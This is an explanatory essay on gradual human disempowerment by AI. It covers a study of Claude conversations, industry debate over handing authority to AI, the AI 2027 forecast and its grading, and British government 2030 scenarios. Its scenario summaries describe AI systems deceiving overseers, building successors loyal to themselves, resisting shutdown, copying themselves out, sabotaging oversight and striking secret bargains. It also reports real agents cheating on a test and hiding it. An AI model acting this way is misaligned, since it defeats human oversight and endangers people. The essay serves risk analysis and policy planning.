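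Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, and it gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

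Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, so this does not prove that the assistant was getting worse. More troublingly, users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a reason not to rely on people to object, at least when they are served well while losing independence.

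The study does not show whether humanity is losing influence over its institutions, because it examines one conversation at a time and its definition of disempowerment excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to steer by the stars after using satellite navigation. Loss of skill can still matter to an institution, for example when a water utility's staff forget how to run the pumps. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams increasingly approve work that does not reflect their values, then more of the economy and culture will stop reflecting human values too.

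A direct test would need different data. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Some of these measures would be hard to interpret, because laws were complex long before AI, and decisions by a manager who approves whatever the software recommends would probably count as human decisions.

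### Handing over control willingly

The argument so far treats a loss of control as bad, but Nyholm (2022), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, denies that control is always good. On this view, self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may also be wrong. Vacek (2023) replied that people should have limited yet considerable control over AI.

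Nyholm's argument is about control over AI systems, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about people's influence over their own societies, which is closer to self-control. A society could give AI systems considerable freedom and still govern itself, so his argument does not show that disempowerment is harmless. It does count against the assumption that more control over AI is always better.

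Others defend a handover on practical grounds. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical for people to insist on deciding. They often compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. The comparison works for individual tasks, because a city that allows driverless taxis can later withdraw its permission and so has only delegated the driving. It is harder to see how people would withdraw permission from a system that ran the courts, the police and the economy. If they could not, they would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

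This became a public dispute among AI companies in late 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. In November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the opinions were his own.

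In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he feared extinction more. Teslo adds that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities.

On 25 November the news site Axios connected this view with Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who said a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A product slide from several years earlier, made public in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

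Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. He also described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. The article also reported his view that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI in public and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

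Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei rejected the charge the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not trade away self-determination for safety or efficiency. He compared the question to the old argument for autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. Castro adds that Amodei referred to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic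 oversight and warned of tyranny through AI.

He also said that the article had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he thought more autonomy of the second kind was clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and expected it to save many lives. But he said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, or to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report.

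Most of the remarks that Axios quoted concern tasks, so they fit the distinction Amodei drew. His description of an economy in which AI distributes resources fits less easily, although he presented it as one possibility and not as a plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Unnamed sources can establish that some Anthropic employees favour a handover, but not how many, and Amodei's denial concerns his own beliefs.

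Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios account uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He doubts the slide went through full corporate approval.

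Governing and completing a task are hardest to tell apart when the task is to build the next AI system. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the company says each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not specify where the limit should be. Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building them.

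## AI 2027: a dated forecast of humans losing control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a much faster loss of control than gradual disempowerment and, unlike that argument, gives dates. The scenario starts in mid-2025, and the loss of control begins inside an AI company that hands its own research to AI systems. In one ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other people stay in control.

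Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Separate forecasts on the project's website cover when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, how fast progress will be after that, and what goals the systems might have.

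### A story that is also a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues present AI 2027 as their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, though a scenario need only be coherent. They started from trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They don't recommend either as a plan.

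Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted US chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The title has misled some readers. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the team's medians, the dates by which each member gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each, and spreads the other 45 per cent over later years.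 The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but argues that working through specific hypotheses is still valuable, even when they are unlikely. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening in full, although detail tends to make a story feel more likely. The AI Futures Project therefore checks whether events are roughly following the path of its story, estimates how fast, and adjusts its forecasts, without expecting an exact match.

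Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows. In the scenario, AI greatly speeds up AI research from 2027, which makes the pace hard to predict. They think events from then on could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than described.

### How people lose their grip on the research

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a "progress multiplier", which is how many weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms the company makes in one week. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

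These figures include the effect of some bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 system, which do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier is only 4, partly because experiments still take time and scarce chips. It applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from added computing power, which grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 raises the overall pace to roughly (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times normal.

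As the work speeds up, people need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one, so they rely on an older system, Agent-2, to help. Agent-3 also does much of its reasoning in long strings of numbers instead of English, so researchers can't simply read it. By September, Agent-3 is checking Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's staff have become something like a board of directors, still able to give orders but getting most of their information from the AI systems they are supposed to supervise.

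Part of this has already happened. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that AI now writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the same hearing that researchers had already seen a model whose reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. Kokotajlo and colleagues had mentioned this as another route to the same problem, though the technical change in their story is different.

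In September 2027, circumstantial evidence from tests suggests that Agent-4 is deceiving its overseers and working against them. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind. With research moving 50 times faster than before, a two-month pause would lose more than eight years of work at the old pace.

A real incident in July 2026 raised similar concerns. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 OpenAI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing that agents had cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Outside investigators found out, but Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises.

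Companies and governments also face pressure not to pause. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no company could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, but Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

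The plot of *AI 2027* supports Gallego more than Ernst. China is losing the race and wants an arms-control agreement, but American officials refuse because the United States is winning. The United States would lose so much by pausing partly because it rejects the agreement that would reduce that loss.

### The vote

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The scenario's two endings branch from this decision.

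In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, so the committee allows it more freedom. By December it is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress, who would struggle to do their jobs without it.

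Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The news that month is of a booming economy and friendlier politics. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off, but nobody with the authority to do so sees a reason to.

During 2028 the system still needs permission for major decisions and nearly always gets it. American generals dislike taking people out of the loop but agree because they believe China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems later reach an agreement that both governments mistake for a peace treaty. By 2029 leaders only pretend to lead, and most other people live comfortably on a universal basic income. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone because they want the remaining land.

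Officials in this story still have access to the system long after they have lost control of it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop fails first at sensing, because the committee can still give orders but relies on the system for evidence about whether to give them. Byerley has a similar problem in Asimov's story, but unlike the committee, he suspects something. The ending also combines active and passive loss of control, since Agent-5 works against its overseers while they gradually stop overseeing it.

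In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is working against the company and shuts the AI down, and people remain in control. This ending is less convincing because it assumes that people could shut down such an AI, which is one of the main things in doubt. Kokotajlo later admitted that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and said that it would realistically have found some way to resist.

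### The record to December 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The leading American companies were also closer together than in the story, perhaps two months apart at most instead of three to nine.

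In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although it suspected that it had chosen a poor measure. It also marked down its chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", because it had seen no sign that China was merging its AI projects.

A bigger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these figures, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

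American politicians have also moved early in some respects. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that members of Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

| | In *AI 2027* | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | Research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026; AI does all coding from March 2027 | Speed-up five months ahead of the story, according to Lifland and colleagues |
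| Lab revenue | Leading company at $18 billion a year in late 2025 and $55 billion by the end of 2026 | OpenAI at about $20 billion in late 2025, according to the AI Futures Project |
| Government involvement | China begins to merge its AI projects in mid-2026; Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up a committee in October 2027 | No sign of a Chinese merger by August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project; a Senate hearing and a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026 |
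| Public reaction | A 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026; a fifth of Americans name AI as the top problem by October 2027 | No rise in concern by August 2026 in the survey that the AI Futures Project tracks |

Most of these grades come from the forecasters themselves, but MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions. Its analysis, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found the scenario largely right about revenue, data-centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the story, had put progress at about 70 per cent of the predicted pace until a few weeks earlier.

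The November result is less certain than its headline suggests. In the story, research on algorithms is going 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which raises the overall pace to (1.9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.45 times normal. Lifland and colleagues take METR's central estimate to mean that AI has already raised the overall pace to about 1.7 times normal. But METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would put reality behind the story.

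The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In September he told the Senate there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues all thought this was likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but a change this large suggests that the date could move again.

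None of this tests the claims about exclusion. The correct predictions are mostly about money and technical ability in 2025 and 2026, and the committee's vote and the handover come later. A company's revenue is very weak evidence of whether officials would give up their authority.

### Criticisms and replies

Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". They are right about the form, but the scenario also comes with a spreadsheet of predictions, some of which its authors later marked as wrong. More specific objections are stronger than the charge that it is fiction.

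One uncertainty concerns the model behind the dates. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time they take a human. It found that the time horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that the doublings might keep getting faster, and the forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. If each doubling takes four months, twenty doublings take 80 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, twenty take 35 months, and the model reaches an infinite time horizon after 40 months. Nobody can directly observe which pattern will hold, or how long the horizon must be before AI can replace programmers.

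The forecasters have accepted much of this criticism. In July 2025 they moved the model's median a year and a half later, and they subsequently corrected an error in a published graph. By August 2026 they were relying more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coders. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers when uplift reached 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

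Two other methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Another objection is that the real world is slower than software. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the model before publication and expected a later date because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later they found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. *AI 2027* does account for research bottlenecks, as the modest multiplier for Agent-3 shows, but it covers factories in much less detail. In its scenario, special economic zones with few regulations produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that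 a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a factory cannot build another factory out of cars, and it needs mines, power stations and suppliers that grow at the same rate.

Slower factories would delay the later part of the race ending but would not prevent the loss of control, which happens before the robots arrive. Slow institutions are a bigger problem for the story. In late 2026 the Pentagon struggles to buy AI services because of its bureaucracy, yet a year later cabinet officials and military leaders depend on Agent-5 within weeks of its completion. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that officials would bypass the usual procedures to use such a useful system, as many do with their phones, but they don't explain why the secure parts of government would move so quickly.

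The AI Futures Project has since said that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate delay by governments. Stating this makes the forecasts clearer, but the assumption leaves out much of what FutureSearch was worried about.

Critics also object that a single storyline may lead readers to prepare for that future and neglect others. Kokotajlo and colleagues said from the start that they were depicting one of many possible futures, and offered prizes for the best alternatives. Still, their two endings explore different decisions from the same starting point, in which one American company dominates, it has one close Chinese rival, and an AI system turns against its makers by September 2027. A set of scenarios without probabilities would cover more starting points but be harder to prove wrong.

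### Readers in government

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though this does not show that the scenario changed a White House decision. The scenario also drew wide press attention, including a long New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

Kokotajlo's appearance before the Senate subcommittee is the clearest sign of official interest. He asked for much more openness from AI companies and proposed cutting the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to, for example, 10 per cent. The hearing was mainly about the Hugging Face break-in, so *AI 2027* was only part of the reason he was invited.

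By then the group had moved from prediction to advice. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is therefore not evidence of whether governments would adopt the plan or whether it would work.

### What changes when the AI systems compete

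In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld changed two main assumptions of AI 2027: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld kept the dates the same to make the effects of these changes easier to see.

The competing companies rush their products to market. One company's system removes a safety check while updating hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths make the public and the government more alert, so when evidence against Agent-4 emerges, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. But Agent-4 has already arranged for China to steal a copy, and it later spreads other copies around the world. More than a dozen governments agree to run Agent-4 because they distrust the United States and believe they can shut it down whenever they like.

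By December 2027, Agent-4 and a Chinese system can threaten a devastating war. They negotiate with Elara-3, an American system that is on humanity's side, and the three agree to divide the universe. Elara-3 gets a quarter of space to look after on behalf of the United States and its allies, and the other two share the rest. A public arms-control treaty hides the bargain from everyone except the highest levels of the American government.

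Everyone is eventually shut out in the race ending, but in Veld's version who is shut out depends on where people live and whom they trusted. America's closest allies get votes on some important decisions. China's leaders and other authoritarian governments lose power after the AI systems they relied on abandon them. Ordinary Americans are on the winning side but have no say in the bargain. Humanity keeps the Earth and loses three-quarters of space, which is close to the case Bales hesitated to call disempowerment.

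This result doesn't come from competition alone, because Veld also assumed that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is more competent and AI is better at manipulating people. He says Elara-3 turns out well partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. A better test of competition's effect would add the rival companies and change nothing else.

Veld tried endings without the secret bargain, but they ran into problems. He was surprised that his ending came so close to the original slowdown ending, and wondered whether the similarity reflected something real about the world or only a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo thought the sequence of upheaval and treaty was a little too fast and optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

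## The British government's AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 so that departments could check whether their plans would work in more than one future. The paper gives five short accounts of the year 2030 without identifying any as the most likely, whereas *AI 2027* tells one story with two endings.

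### From 32 combinations to five

The office built its first set quickly in 2023, before that November's AI Safety Summit, with help from more than 70 experts. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) explains the procedure. The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are both important to the future of AI and hard to foresee:

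- what AI systems can do
- who owns them and who can use them
- how safe they are
- how widely people and businesses use them
- how far countries cooperate

The team then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. For example, big technology companies could control most access, or it could be open to many small developers. Choosing one outcome for each uncertainty gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which is too many to write up, and some make no sense.

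The team reduced the number using general morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into variables and lists the possible states of each. Analysts then compare the states two at a time and discard every combination that contains a pair they reject. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives three grounds for rejecting a pair: a logical contradiction, a judgement that the two states are very unlikely to occur together in practice, or a value judgement, which analysts should use with care and label as such.

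Suppose, as an invented example, that one outcome is "AI runs most of the country's waterworks" and another is "AI systems often fail without warning". One analyst argues that the two are logically compatible but unrealistic together, because no utility would keep such unreliable software. Another replies that a utility might install the software before its faults appeared, and by the time they did, have no staff who could run the works by hand. If the first analyst's view prevails, 8 of the 32 combinations are removed, because the other three uncertainties can each go either way (2³ = 8). Those eight include every future in which people depend on a failing system, as they do in "The Machine Stops". So if analysts assume that people will behave sensibly, a consistency test can remove the cases a government most needs to plan for.

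The real tests left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting, rather than the most likely. Ritchey reports that consistency tests can typically remove 90 per cent of combinations or more, but these removed only 59 per cent. Comparing pairs also saved no work, since the five uncertainties produce 40 pairs of outcomes and only 32 full combinations. It saves a lot of work in Ritchey's example of seven variables with six states each, which has 756 pairs and 279,936 combinations. For the British team, the main benefit was probably that someone had to give a reason for each exclusion.

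The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same method for a set of scenarios it completed in April 2025, and published some of its reasons for excluding futures. CFG reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It rejected any future with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because it thought governments would make AI a national security priority only if AI research were automated. This judgement removes 128 combinations, but it is open to doubt, since countries have raced to build weapons that could not improve themselves. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause no large-scale harm. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. That is a reasonable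 way to choose what to warn about, but the remaining scenarios are therefore not a fair sample of what might happen.

### What changed in 2026

The office updated its scenarios because AI had advanced quickly. It cites METR's estimate that leading systems could complete 4-minute software tasks about half the time in March 2024, and 12-hour tasks at the same rate in February 2026. It revised the evidence and renamed some of the uncertainties. It also added a sixth, labour displacement, after reviewers' comments prompted the team to separate AI's effect on jobs from the uncertainty about how widely people use it.

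Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. For the update, it revised the scenarios and scored each one from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond that of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
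|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn has a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and most organisations give AI little freedom to act alone. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best private ones, which makes Britain less dependent on American companies but also helps criminals. Operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown, so the office treats loss of control as a danger from less capable AI too.

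Augmented Growth is a new scenario. The office had deliberately left favourable futures out of the first set because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. In Augmented Growth, wages rise, public services improve and people stay in the loop for most tasks, but many workers cannot do their jobs without AI and struggle when it fails.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but people keep their place in the economy only in Augmented Growth, where law, custom and a shortage of computing power slow automation enough for the labour market to adapt. If the office is right that both futures are plausible, AI capability alone is not enough to predict whether people will keep their influence. Scoring labour displacement separately from capability makes this easier to see.

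No scenario in the first set combined a safety score of 1 or 2 with a score of 4 or 5 for use. The update added one that does, Take-Off, which describes a society that depends heavily on AI it cannot trust, much like the waterworks in the invented example.

### Transformation Economy

From 2029, AI in this scenario can do most of what a remote worker can do, and it generally does what its operators intend. Two American companies supply the systems that most people use. An AI worker costs much less than a human one, so most firms automate many of the jobs that could be done remotely. Unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the people replaced find new work, many of them for lower pay. Firms largely stop recruiting beginners but still want experienced staff.

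In one scenario, AI does most office work without human involvement. Teams of AI agents carry out whole projects, while managers still make the final decisions on major strategy. But managers overrule the AI less and less, and their influence gradually declines even though nobody has taken away their authority.

A manager who approves all of the software's recommendations is still only delegating, as long as he could refuse them. Refusing would become harder if nobody on his staff knew the work well enough to tell when the software was wrong. The collapse in recruitment makes this likely, because firms that hire no beginners will eventually run out of experts.

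Workers in this scenario lose income and bargaining power to employers and asset owners. Britain loses influence to the United States, because profits go abroad and access to the best systems can depend on a country's diplomatic position. The British government collects less income tax and pays more in welfare, while foreign companies keep most of the profits from AI. This leaves it worse off than an oil-rich state that can ignore its taxpayers because it has oil revenue.

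No AI system escapes human control in this scenario, so it falls outside the international definition of loss of control and is closer to gradual disempowerment. The office expects people to become increasingly disempowered in the years to 2040 as they delegate more important decisions to AI, even if the systems remain secure. It also warns that the United States could nationalise its leading AI companies and restrict access to their systems. British customers might then be unable to regain access by paying more.

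### Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029 and rapidly improves itself. The leading American companies have joined the government in a partnership that controls the most advanced systems. The American government gets exclusive access at first. Britain and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China is close behind, and fear of losing the race leads officials to dismiss safety concerns.

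During training, the leading system acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence, but its operators have not recognised this. It now runs critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. People still sign off major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

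The plot resembles the race ending of *AI 2027* but starts later and stops before the outcome is clear. For the decade after 2030, the office lists possibilities such as disrupted national infrastructure, manipulation of powerful people and, at worst, a threat to human survival.

The public and America's allies lose timely access to the best AI, and the partnership decides how long they wait. The partnership has better access than anyone else, but it has lost control to the system. British officials who negotiated earlier access would therefore gain less safety than they might expect, and could bring the system into British infrastructure sooner.

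Managers in both scenarios approve almost everything. In Transformation Economy the decisions still broadly serve the organisation's aims, while in Take-Off each approval gives a deceptive system more freedom. A government that measured how often people overrule AI would see the rate fall in both, so it would need other evidence to tell which scenario it was in, such as tests of what the systems do when they appear to be unobserved.

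### Leaving out likelihoods

The office considers estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report. It argues that under deep uncertainty, people may not even know the range of possible outcomes, and that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. CFG considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, preferring to help readers understand each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

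Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, officials can discuss how Take-Off would affect a hospital even if they disagree about how likely it is. The omission also makes it harder to dismiss a scenario merely because it seems unlikely.

The scenarios are harder to use for spending decisions, which depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a backup control system costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage in Take-Off but do nothing useful in any other scenario. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5 per cent (100 ÷ 2,000). The scenarios can help officials estimate the damage, but not whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Someone who sees five scenarios may unconsciously give each a 20 per cent chance just because there are five.

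The scenarios still reflect some judgements about likelihood. Analysts rejected implausible combinations, and the office describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, which readers could easily take for a central forecast. But because the scenarios have no stated probabilities, nobody can grade them the way the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*.

An older model shows that adding numbers does not necessarily solve the problem. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 variables with three or four possible states each, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people with varying expertise to rate the states, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They averaged the ratings for pairs of states, used an algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into groups,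 and wrote four futures from the results:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and AI develops slowly.
- In Accelerating Change, technology companies gain power at the expense of states.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, advanced abilities emerge from many connected AI agents, which are hard to control.
- In Emergence, a sudden leap in ability during an arms race produces a system that may seek power. Kilian and colleagues rated this future somewhat unlikely but very high in impact.

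These ratings are not probabilities. Respondents gave 42 per cent to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66 per cent to 20–40 years and 43 per cent to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151 per cent even though only one of the three can be right. Kilian and colleagues also averaged the ratings for human-level AI (51 per cent) and a competitive transition (55 per cent) to get 53 per cent for the combination. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28 per cent. The ratings can show which states respondents found more plausible, but an official could not use them to decide whether to buy the £100 million backup.

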